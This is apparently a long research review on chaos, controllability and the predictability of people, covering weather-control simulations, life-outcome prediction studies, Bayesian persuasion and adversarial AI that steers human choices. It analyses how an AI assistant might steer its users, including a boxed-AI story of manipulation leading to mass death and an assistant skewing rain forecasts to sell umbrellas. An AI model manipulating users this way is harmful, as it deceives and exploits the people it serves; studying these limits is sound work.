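Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials of each version, each lasting about 107 orbits, and counted a trial as a success only if the system never left its wing. Random pushes were ineffective. Aimed pushes worked at a size of just over 0.04, which is about 3 percent of the measurement error and about an eighth of the error in the controller's estimate of the system's position. They worked even when the controller could change only $y$ or only $z$. Such a small push can work because the three estimates tend to differ along the directions in which small differences grow fastest, so the differences show which way to push even when the system's exact position is unknown.

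Control mostly failed when the forecasts covered less than about 2.5 orbits. A crossing takes about 2.3 orbits to develop on average, so a shorter forecast often misses it. A late warning also leaves less time for the effect of the pushes to grow. Seven pushes of 0.05 move the system by at most 0.35. At the average growth rate, that displacement reaches about 5 after four orbits but only about 2 after two and a half.

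The controller often made mistakes. Sometimes it pushed when nature was not about to cross to the other wing, and sometimes nature was still heading there after a push. With small pushes, the false alarms did no harm. Salles, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Unsupervised neural network for dynamics control under chaotic regime* and found that one reason was that nature was often going to cross a little later anyway. The pushes that seemed to fail were essential because their effects accumulated, and control became much worse when Miyoshi and Sun left them out. Together, the pushes shifted the system into a calmer part of its wing, where it moved only about half as far per time step as it did without control. The controller was therefore making the system easier to predict as well as responding to predictions.

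### From three variables to a storm

Miyoshi later described forecasting and control as mirror images, an idea summarised in *Taming the Butterfly* (2026) from RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where he works. A forecaster uses measurements to bring a model closer to nature, and a controller uses pushes to bring nature closer to a preferred model run. Yohei Sawada of the University of Tokyo had already applied this resemblance in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024). His controller treats the desired future as a measurement. The forecasting software calculates what present state would fit that measurement, and the difference between this state and the actual one determines the push.

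In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a cyclone in a realistic weather model. The controller had 100 forecasts and could remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 kilometres of the storm's centre. It corrected its plan every hour for three days, each time using a forecast only one hour long. The storm weakened in five of six experiments, all except the one that confined the intervention to the fewest places. In the successful runs, the controller dried the air about 250 kilometres from the centre, so less moisture reached the ring of thunderstorms around the eye.

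Because the controller kept moving its target, it may need to treat less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time. Ocean cooling in an earlier study, which did not adapt this way, required about 100,000 square kilometres. But the pushes were still large, and would require cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25 to 50 percent. Sawada and colleagues say they have not shown that people can control cyclones.

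Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) made the pushes more local in *Ensemble Kalman-guided model predictive path integral control*, letting the controller change only one point at a time on a 16,384-point grid in a simplified atmosphere. The controller used Sawada's method to suggest where to push, then simulated 40 variations and averaged them, giving more weight to those that worked better. Over ten simulated days, this lowered the peak wind in a chosen region further than Sawada's method alone, generally with smaller pushes.

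A controller may also need to follow only a small part of a system. In a simulated turbulent flow, *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (2026) reduces the state to two numbers. On a plot of these numbers, ordinary states form a ring and violent bursts fall inside it. A simple rule that pushed the flow back towards the ring once per time unit prevented every burst in the test run. The energy of the pushes never exceeded about half a percent of the flow's energy. The flow still moved unpredictably around the ring, but preventing bursts didn't require controlling that motion.

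AI weather models make the search for good pushes much faster. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, used GenCast, an AI model that forecasts 12 hours at a time, to design changes in wind and temperature that would reduce rain in a chosen area. They tested it on 219 extreme downpours from 2022, and each took about eight seconds. In the examples they mapped, some of the rain moved to neighbouring regions, as one would expect of real rain. A rival method that optimised the push more directly made nearly all the rain disappear from the forecast, in some cases without affecting the neighbouring regions. It had exploited a weakness in the model, and its push would probably have had a different effect in the real atmosphere. This can easily happen when a controller relies on a flawed model.

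The sensitivities that AI models learn are at least partly real, though. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) uses another AI model, FuXi, to find the small changes that most alter a cyclone's path over five days, and these changes also grow quickly in conventional physics-based models.

All of these results come from simulations. A Japanese research programme aims to control extreme weather by 2050, and its funding agency, JST (2026), reports a 4 percent cut in a region's accumulated rainfall, also in a simulation. Project Stormfury, the best-known attempt on real storms, began seeding hurricanes with silver iodide in the 1960s but never established that this weakened them.

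Size is a more basic obstacle than engineering. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, argues that nobody could hold the whole atmosphere to a chosen course, because that would take large pushes almost everywhere. A controller might manage one region for a while, until disturbances flow in from outside. The time it has is roughly

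$$T_{\text{control}} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{(\gamma+\lambda)\,g_{\text{in}}}{b\,g_{\text{out}}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the rate at which the pushes shrink the gap between the actual and desired weather in the region, and $b$ is how strongly the outside affects the inside. The initial gaps inside and outside the region are $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$. Because of the logarithm, stronger pushes bring quickly diminishing returns, as better measurements do. If $\gamma$ is already much larger than $\lambda$, making it ten times larger adds about $\ln(10)/\lambda$, which is what a forecaster gains by making measurements ten times more accurate.

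Sawada tested the formula on 100 pairs of simulated flows. Pushes spread over the whole area could bring a flow onto its target and keep it there, while equally dense and strong pushes in one small region worked only briefly. The controller did better when the target differed from the flow's natural course mainly inside that region. Even then it eventually failed, so Sawada concludes that a weather controller must keep choosing new targets. It could try to prevent dangerous storms as they arose, but could not choose next year's weather.

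### What a single answer lacks

The successful controllers all had an estimate of the present state, a model of how the system responds to pushes, and repeated chances to make corrections. An assistant giving a single text answer can have the first two. The weather assistant has the time and its user's question, and may have much more information about her from earlier conversations. Its training on human writing also gives it some ability to predict how a reader will respond.

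The assistant lacks a *feedback loop*, in which the sender observes the effect of one output before choosing the next. If a colleague lends her an umbrella at the lift, the assistant doesn't find out and can't send a second message to get her to the umbrella stall. In the Lorenz model, a controller with only one push could determine which wing the system was in for about five orbits at best, whereas a controller with the same knowledge that pushed repeatedly kept it in one wing for all 107. A single answer can therefore steer events within the assistant's prediction horizon, such as when she leaves work, but it has little control over anything that depends on a long series of accidents.

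One important exception is that the reader can supply the feedback herself. If the message persuades her that she must reach the stall before it closes, she will take a taxi when the tram is late and ask for directions when she gets lost. The assistant doesn't need to foresee these problems. An answer that gives someone a goal, or a plan with instructions for what to do when things go wrong, can have a predictable effect even if nobody could predict the events that lead to it. A longer conversation also restores some of the feedback, since the assistant can see from each reply what its last message did.

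### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts investigated what chaos implies for an AI far more intelligent than any human. They criticised a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. The change sets off a chain of events, too complicated for humans to follow, that ends with factories that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the story ridiculous because some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic, and no intelligence could then predict the result. The organisation concedes that few people's worries about AI depend on the story.

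Heninger and Johnson argue more broadly that chaos limits how good anyone can get at some skills. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and computers play chess much better than the best humans. But in pinball, each bounce off a disc multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. An error the width of an atom grows to about the width of the ball in a dozen bounces, so greater intelligence would not help anyone predict the ball's path much further.

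AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to manipulation. An AI might try to manipulate someone by simulating her brain, testing thousands of messages on the copy and sending the one that works best. But individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing substantially in less than a second. AI Impacts infers that, wherever a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original after about a second. Rules of thumb might then be the best available way to predict people, and the limit on persuasion might be fairly low.

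The argument is sound against manipulation that relies on simulating a brain, but much weaker against manipulation in general. A woman's colleagues may know that she will go home early if it rains, even though nobody can predict which of her neurons will fire in a few seconds. AI Impacts acknowledges that some parts of the brain are not chaotic and that the statistics of chaotic behaviour can be predictable. How predictable people are in practice has to be measured. AI Impacts says it had not yet checked how well the most skilled human brainwashers do, which would be more direct evidence about the limits of persuasion than the behaviour of neurons.

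Critics replied that the investigation had confused predicting a system with controlling it. Some argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, since anyone who knows its state and laws well enough can redirect it with almost no force. The Lorenz experiment supports this argument, provided the controller can keep pushing. AI Impacts had itself noted that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust their actions daily.

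Fast action can also replace prediction. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is highly unstable, but fast control systems hold it in place by correcting small deviations before they become complicated. A rigid pendulum will balance upside down without any forecasting if its pivot vibrates quickly enough.

The critics argue most convincingly that a good planner avoids situations it can't predict. Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and repeat this until they are too tired to continue. Heninger and Johnson had already acknowledged this strategy, though they said it makes the game boring. An AI asked for a plan could likewise choose steps that work in any weather. People reached the Moon despite living in an unpredictable world, so chaos doesn't make planning impossible.

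Heninger and Johnson make a weaker claim. AI Impacts considers an argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that humans assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, because intelligence matters less for long-term goals. It judges this conclusion unlikely, since humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about how many useful plans avoid chaos, which the mathematics of chaos cannot settle.

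One participant in the dispute challenged the view that chaotic systems are easy to steer. Nothing in the Lorenz model counteracts a push, but the world contains other controllers with their own aims. If they notice the effects of an AI's small push sooner than the AI does and respond faster, they can undo it with much less intelligence than the AI used to design it. An AI in a chat learns what its user did only if she writes back, while her friends and colleagues may see her every day. People can also deliberately make themselves harder to predict by tossing a coin to make a decision.

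## How far people and societies can be predicted

Researchers have tested how predictable people are by comparing models' predictions with what people do, because chaos in the brain does not settle the question. So far, models predict how a group will react to a message far better than they predict how one person's life will be going in six years.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test was a contest described by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents at the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. On some visits they also tested the children's vocabulary, weighed them and took notes on the home, and when the children were 9 they questioned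 them and their teachers. Contestants had to predict what the researchers found when the children were 15, before outsiders could see the new data.

The organisers gave each team 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance, measured with four survey questions), the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted, the main caregiver had lost a job, or the caregiver had joined a job-training programme. They saw these outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest. This is easier than a true forecast, because teams could train their models on other 15-year-olds in the same year.

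The organisers scored each set of predictions with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is what happened to family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and giving every family the average scores 0. Of the 160 teams, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An $R^2$ of 0.2 makes the typical error about 11 percent smaller than guessing the average would, and an $R^2$ of 0.05 makes it less than 3 percent smaller.

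The best entries were only slightly better than a simple four-variable baseline, and many were worse. The baseline used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age nine. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and they mostly failed on the same children. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview about the contest that he had expected much better predictions and still wasn't sure how to make sense of the results.

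A model can make useful predictions about a rare event and still have a low $R^2$. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* (2025) reports that 6 percent of the families in the training data were evicted, and warns against comparing $R^2$ between outcomes that differ in how common they are. Suppose a model correctly divides the families into one half with a 3 percent risk and another half with a 9 percent risk. A landlord or a charity could use that threefold difference, but the model's $R^2$ would be only 0.016. The low scores in the Challenge show that nobody could say which families would be evicted, but they leave open whether anyone could tell whose risk was higher.

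### Why the grades were hard to predict

Sara McLanahan, who had led the original study since the 1990s, saw two possible explanations: either luck plays a major role in people's lives, or social scientists' theories leave out important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). To find out, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families and interviewed 73 people. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the winning model had predicted, and the main interviewer in each case did not know how the child's grades compared with the prediction.

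They split the average squared error into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat f(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\big].$$

Here $Y$ is a child's grade average, $X$ is everything the survey recorded about the child, and $\hat f(X)$ is the prediction. The first term on the right is *irreducible error*. Children with identical survey records still get different grades, and no method that uses only those records can predict the differences. The second term is *learning error*, which arises because the model must estimate the average grade for each kind of child from limited data.

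The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last survey her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to fail at school. Charles attended an online school from the family dining room and did well, except in the one term that counted, when he worked in the basement and played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, and he got 1.75. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, which no survey question covered. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option on the survey, which put her in the same category as children whose relationships with their mothers were far less violent.

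Collecting more data would reduce some of the prediction error. Asking more questions reduces irreducible error but makes learning harder, because 12,942 variables with only two values each would allow far more combinations than people who have ever lived. Adding more families reduces learning error but would not reveal that Bella's father was about to die. Lundberg and colleagues expect low predictability to be normal for outcomes like these, except probably for outcomes that closely follow their own past values and for predictions over very short periods, such as a day.

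Whether an error is irreducible also depends on what the forecaster knows. A system that heard from Charles and Bella every week would have known about the basement, and might have learned about Bella's father within days. The interviews are strong evidence that a teenager's grades can't be forecast well from data that ends at age nine, but much weaker evidence that a system in regular contact with the teenager would also fail.

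### Records of whole populations

Four thousand families is a small sample for machine learning. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues used daily records on the six million residents of Denmark in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023). They turned each life into a kind of text, in which a diagnosis, a pay rise or a change of address is a short sentence, and trained a model called life2vec on these texts much as language models are trained. The model then predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would survive the next four years. They concluded that individual lives can be predicted accurately after all.

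The paper's main result is a score of 0.41 on a corrected version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. The score was 11 percent better than those of rival methods. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 people die, and that a model marks 100 people as likely to die, of whom 42 do. Its score is then 0.41. It has missed 58 deaths and raised 58 false alarms, yet its accuracy is about 98.8 percent. Predicting that everyone will live would be about 99 percent accurate but score 0. In a group where half the people died, the same score of 0.41 could go with an accuracy of only 70 percent. An accuracy figure for such a model therefore means little without the death rate in the group it was tested on.

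The life2vec model also does not predict the date or cause of anyone's death. It did better on people with more entries in their health records, as one would expect, since serious illness often leads to hospital visits. Identifying 42 of 100 deaths in advance would be impressive and useful to an insurer, but it is much less than predicting the course of a person's life.

A Dutch contest came closer to a direct comparison of methods. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) had 147 researchers predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some teams used government records on about six million people, and others used a detailed survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people. The best model based on the records identified 64 percent of the people who had a child,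 and 55 percent of the people it predicted would have a child did. A version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model did slightly worse than a standard method built from decision trees. The comparison is a little unfair to life2vec, because the organisers withheld the most sensitive medical data.

Predictions from the small survey were at least as good as those from the records of the whole country. The best survey model found 66 percent of the new parents, and 91 percent of the people it picked were new parents. Part of this advantage came from the higher share of new parents in the survey, but some remained after Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this. Much of the rest came from asking people whether they planned to have children, and when. On the F1 score, which combines the two percentages and has a maximum of 1, a model that used only this information got 0.64, and the best model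 with all the survey data got 0.76. People often tell an assistant their plans, so its chat history may predict what they will do better than national records can.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error comes from chance. They simulated couples who all act on their plans but may conceive in the first month or the thirtieth, and may lose a pregnancy. Even a model with full information about everything except these chance events could reach an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the data and on how often contraception fails. The real models scored well below this range, so some of their errors came from missing information, weak methods or other kinds of luck. Data on more people would have helped little, since the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000.

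Births and grades might be unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used the American study again to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Using a single well-chosen variable instead of the whole procedure typically lowered $R^2$ by only 0.01. These were standard methods, and newer ones might do better.

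The most predictable outcomes were lasting ones, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other ($R^2$ of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Sex and height at nine predicted height at 15 about as well as the best model did. Averages over many questions were also somewhat easier to predict than single answers, because accidents that affect single answers partly cancel out in the average.

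Some newer models do well on a different task, predicting the next event in a person's life. The language model in *LifeSentence* (2026) reads a person's history up to a random point and predicts the next recorded event and the person's age when it happens. It gets both right 35.3 percent of the time, more than twice as often as the next best method. This is an advance, but the next event is often only a short time away and may follow a timetable, as finishing school does. A few hundred words of someone's own writing can also be informative. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) bases the finding in its title on essays by people born in Britain in 1958.

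### Hits and cascades

When people copy each other, even knowing everything about each person may not be enough to predict what the group will do. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this in 2006 with an experiment called Music Lab. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the titles. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and saw how often others in the same world had downloaded each song.

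The eight worlds began identically and ended up with different hits. The best songs, as judged by the visitors who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. One song that those visitors ranked 26th came first in one world and 40th in another. Sorting the songs by popularity, which strengthened the influence of earlier visitors, made the results more unequal and harder to predict. No survey of musical taste could have removed this uncertainty, because visitors to each world had the same tastes on average.

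Predictions of online sharing have a similar limit. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how far posts would spread on Twitter, and their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated the spread of posts on an artificial network to see how well any forecaster could do. The realistic limits were close to their models' accuracy, and Martin and colleagues expect even lower limits for other social systems.

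A simple model shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose that each person who shares a post causes an average of 0.9 others to share it, with the exact number varying at random (a Poisson distribution). An average post then reaches 10 people, counting the first, but the standard deviation is 30. About 41 percent of posts go no further than the first person, and a few reach hundreds. Even a forecaster who knows the 0.9 exactly can't tell in advance which posts will spread widely. A forecaster who is unsure whether it is 0.9 or 0.95 also doesn't know whether the average reach is 10 or 20.

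The total reach of 1,000 such posts is easier to predict than the reach of one. If the posts spread independently, their total reach will be about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 950, so the standard deviation falls from three times the expected reach to less than a tenth of it. But in Music Lab, adding more listeners to a world did not average out the early accidents, because the listeners within each world were not independent.

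An unpredictable market may still be easy to influence. In 2008 Salganik and Watts reversed the displayed ranking in a similar market, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, but the very best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded less music overall. Someone who controls the displayed counts can therefore affect the outcome much more than a forecaster who only watches them. This requires control over what thousands of people see, which an assistant answering one person doesn't have.

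### Survey answers and simulated people

People's reactions a few minutes after reading a text are much easier to predict than the course of their lives. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments that had shown different messages or questions to representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 predict how people would answer each version. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the correlation was no lower for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained. However, the model tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

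The same year, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to copy individuals rather than predict effects on groups. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and had the model answer a standard social survey in that person's place. The copies matched 69 percent of the answers. People matched only 81 percent of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the copies were about 85 percent as good as the people at reproducing the original answers. But copies given only facts such as age, sex and race reached about 71 percent by the same measure, so the interviews added only about 14 percentage points.

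Matching answers is also an easy standard when most people give the same answer, because a copy that always picked the most common one would score well without any information about the person. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues used a harder test in 2025, with copies based on several hundred answers from each person. Across 19 new studies, the correlation between a copy's answers and the real person's averaged only about 0.2, and the copies varied less than real people do. With a correlation that low, a sender who tested a message on the copies would learn a fair amount about how readers in general would respond, but little about which readers would respond differently. All these studies used models that are now old, so their results are better read as a minimum for how well models can predict people.

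### Forecasting world events

Elections, wars and car sales result from the combined actions of many people, and AI has become very good at forecasting them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions that resolve within months. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system, though professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 AI systems lost by 12 points.

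Other comparisons have produced similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best systems had probably caught up with people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best humans on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they could not compete. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before.

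A tie with the best humans shows how skilled an AI is relative to them, but not how much of world politics is predictable. If a question is close to a coin toss, a superb forecaster and a good one will both say 50 percent and tie. Still, after these results people can no longer reassure themselves, as many did, that they will always understand the political consequences of an AI's answers better than the AI does.

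### How far ahead an answer could be aimed

An assistant can often predict what its user will do with an answer in the next few hours, especially if she has told it her plans. It can also predict roughly how a large number of readers will react, as long as they don't mainly copy one another. It would be much worse at predicting what one reader's life will look like in six years. The measures in these studies are too different to put on one scale, so we can't use them to set an exact date at which aiming becomes impossible.

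The predictability of marriage and income suggests a way around the six-year limit. An assistant could steer toward a distant effect more reliably by bringing about something soon that tends to last. If it persuades a reader to sign a thirty-year mortgage this week, she will probably still be making payments in six years, although the assistant can't predict much else about her by then.

All of these forecasts, except those for the survey experiments and Music Lab's false rankings, concern what will happen if nobody interferes. Steering depends on the difference a message makes, and we can forecast an outcome well without knowing that difference. People who say they plan to have a child are much more likely to have one, but getting someone to tick that box on a survey would not cause them to have a child. Height at 15 is among the most predictable outcomes Cantrell and colleagues found, but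 no message will change it much.

The reverse also happens, and it matters more for safety. Suppose a message raises each reader's chance of joining a job-training programme from 10 percent to 12, and half of a million people receive it. Knowing who received the message explains about 0.1 percent of the variation in who joins, an $R^2$ of 0.001. Even the disappointing scores in the Fragile Families Challenge were much higher, and nobody could say which readers joined because of the message. But if people decide independently, the sender can be nearly certain of about 10,000 extra participants, give or take a few hundred. The sender needs to know only the average effect of the message to aim at that total, and an experiment on tens of thousands of people could estimate it.

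## How knowing the recipient turns a message into control

To get a particular person to do a particular thing, a sender needs a model of that person, not just knowledge of a message's average effect. A better model should give the sender more control, and economists have calculated how much more for an idealised recipient. In experiments on real people, knowing how people in general respond has helped a great deal, while personal details have so far added little.

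### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard calculation comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge convicts if the judge's estimate reaches 0.5. The prosecutor can't lie or hide results, but he designs the investigation, for instance by choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows which investigation he chose, and that he chose it to get convictions.

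If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation settles every case, she convicts the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. He gets the most convictions with a test that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent get a "guilty" report. The report raises the probability of guilt to exactly 0.5, and the judge convicts all 60.

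No test could do better. The judge's belief can rise or fall after a report, but on average it must equal the prior probability $p$. If she convicts only when her belief is at least $t$, then $p$ must be at least $t$ times the probability of a conviction, so

$$P(\text{convict}) \le \frac{p}{t} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6.$$

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she correctly acquits 40 defendants and correctly convicts 30, so she is still right in 70.

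The umbrella assistant could treat its user the same way. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days, and she buys an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least half. If the assistant forecasts rain on every wet day and on three in seven dry days, it sells her an umbrella on 60 percent of days, even if she has worked out exactly what it is doing.

This works only if the sender sticks to the policy. A prosecutor who could see the result and then say whatever he liked would always say "guilty", and the judge would ignore him. The prosecutor also needs some randomness in the test. Without it he can only reveal everything or nothing, and *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) puts the conviction rate under full disclosure at 30 percent. A widely used AI system might be bound to a policy in roughly this way, because many users can compare its forecasts with the actual weather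 and learn how often it is wrong.

### What it is worth to know the judge

Now suppose that half of all judges convict at 0.5 and the other half only at 0.75. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method covers this case too, by averaging over the kinds of recipient the sender might face. A prosecutor who doesn't know which judge he has can aim at the lenient one with the test above. It reports "guilty" 60 percent of the time, but only a lenient judge then convicts:

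$$0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3.$$

Or he can aim at the strict judge with a test that reports "guilty" for all guilty defendants and only one in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 10 innocent people get that report, so the probability of guilt is 0.75 and either judge convicts:

$$\frac{0.3}{0.75} = 0.4.$$

Mixing the two tests doesn't help, so 0.4 is the best he can do. A prosecutor who knows the judge uses the first test on lenient judges and the second on strict ones:

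$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5.$$

Identifying the judge therefore gains him 10 extra convictions per 100 cases. For the first 40, he only needs to know what kinds of judges there are.

The lenient judge has good reason to keep her threshold private. When the prosecutor doesn't know it, he gives her the more accurate test, and she reaches the right verdict in 90 cases out of 100 instead of 70.

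In practice, a sender usually has to guess what the recipient is like. Suppose the prosecutor's guess about the judge is right with probability $q$. If he guesses "lenient" and acts on it, he gets a conviction with probability $0.6q$, compared with 0.4 if he plays safe. He should therefore ignore the guess unless $q$ is above two thirds.

| Chance that the guess is right | Best conviction rate |
|---|---|
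| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

A guess about the judge that is right 60 percent of the time contains information, but it doesn't help the prosecutor because it never changes what he should do. Trusting a bad guess is worse than having none, because if he mistakes a strict judge for a lenient one, he gets no convictions.

*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) compares a sender who doesn't know what kinds of recipient there are with one who knows the recipient's preferences exactly. If the first sender knows nothing about those preferences and the world could be in many different states, no strategy guarantees a success rate close to the informed sender's. But if the first sender knows only how the recipient ranks the states (for example, that a buyer prefers a better product to a worse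 one), some strategy keeps the difference in success rates to at most $1/e$, or about 37 percentage points, for every possible recipient. The most valuable thing to know is which facts count in favour and which count against, and for most products and policies this is widely known.

*Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) proves that, in the worst case, a sender who has to discover the recipient's preferences through repeated attempts suffers losses that grow exponentially with the number of possible states. But real people resemble each other, so a sender can learn about one from data on others.

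### An adversary trained on human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that a machine could learn to steer people this way even when it could send them very little information. In their main experiment, a player repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley or sad face showed whether each choice had earned a reward. The researchers designated one square as the target, and before each choice an AI adversary decided which squares would earn a reward if chosen. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't favor the target by giving it more rewards.

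To build the adversary, they first fitted a small neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary, to predict a player's next choice from the game so far. Then they trained the adversary by reinforcement learning in simulated games against this network, because training it against people would have taken far too long. In the real games, the network processed each player's choices and passed a running summary to the adversary, which set the next rewards.

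The 157 people who played against it chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50 percent if they had no preference. Simulated games showed how it did this. It rewarded the target heavily at the start. Once a player had settled on the target, it wasted the other square's rewards by placing them on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. Some simulated players would try the other square once, find nothing and go back to the target. With those players, it put a reward on the other square just after they had left.

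The adversary's success depended on having the right model of the recipient. A version trained against a standard learning algorithm got that algorithm to choose the target 73 percent of the time, but got the network that imitated people to choose it only 58 percent of the time. The version trained on human data got the algorithm to choose the target only 55 percent of the time.

In a second game, players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and had no information about how the player was responding. Players made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random. In the third game, which was about trust, a person could invest money with the adversary over ten rounds. The experimenter tripled each investment, and the adversary decided how much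 to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings was generous early on, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. One trained to equalise earnings used the same method to narrow the gap between its earnings and the investor's.

These games had tiny stakes, and players had no strong prior preference for either square. Still, later work supports the idea that a mathematical model of choice is a practical tool for steering. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced the two-squares task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which launched a competition to bias people's choices as strongly as possible. Some teams designed their reward schedules with quantitative models, and others used psychological rules of thumb. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* describes the contest in full. A schedule built from a quantitative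 model won, according to *Towards Choice Engineering* (2025).

### What makes language models persuasive

A language model can communicate far more than a smiley face, and many people expected it to use personal data to find each reader's weaknesses. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an influential experiment that seemed to confirm this. In it, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person in writing for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people without such facts. When GPT-4 lacked them, the odds were 22 percent higher, which could easily have been chance.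 Human opponents who received the facts did no better than those who didn't.

The 81 percent compares a machine that has personal facts with a human who has none, so it mixes the effect of the facts with the effect of using a machine. *Tailored Truths* (2025) and other works have cited it as the gain from the facts alone. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts gives a gain of 49 percent, with a confidence interval from −3 to +128. The original article called this difference statistically significant because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Author Correction*. The experiment was too small to establish whether the facts helped.

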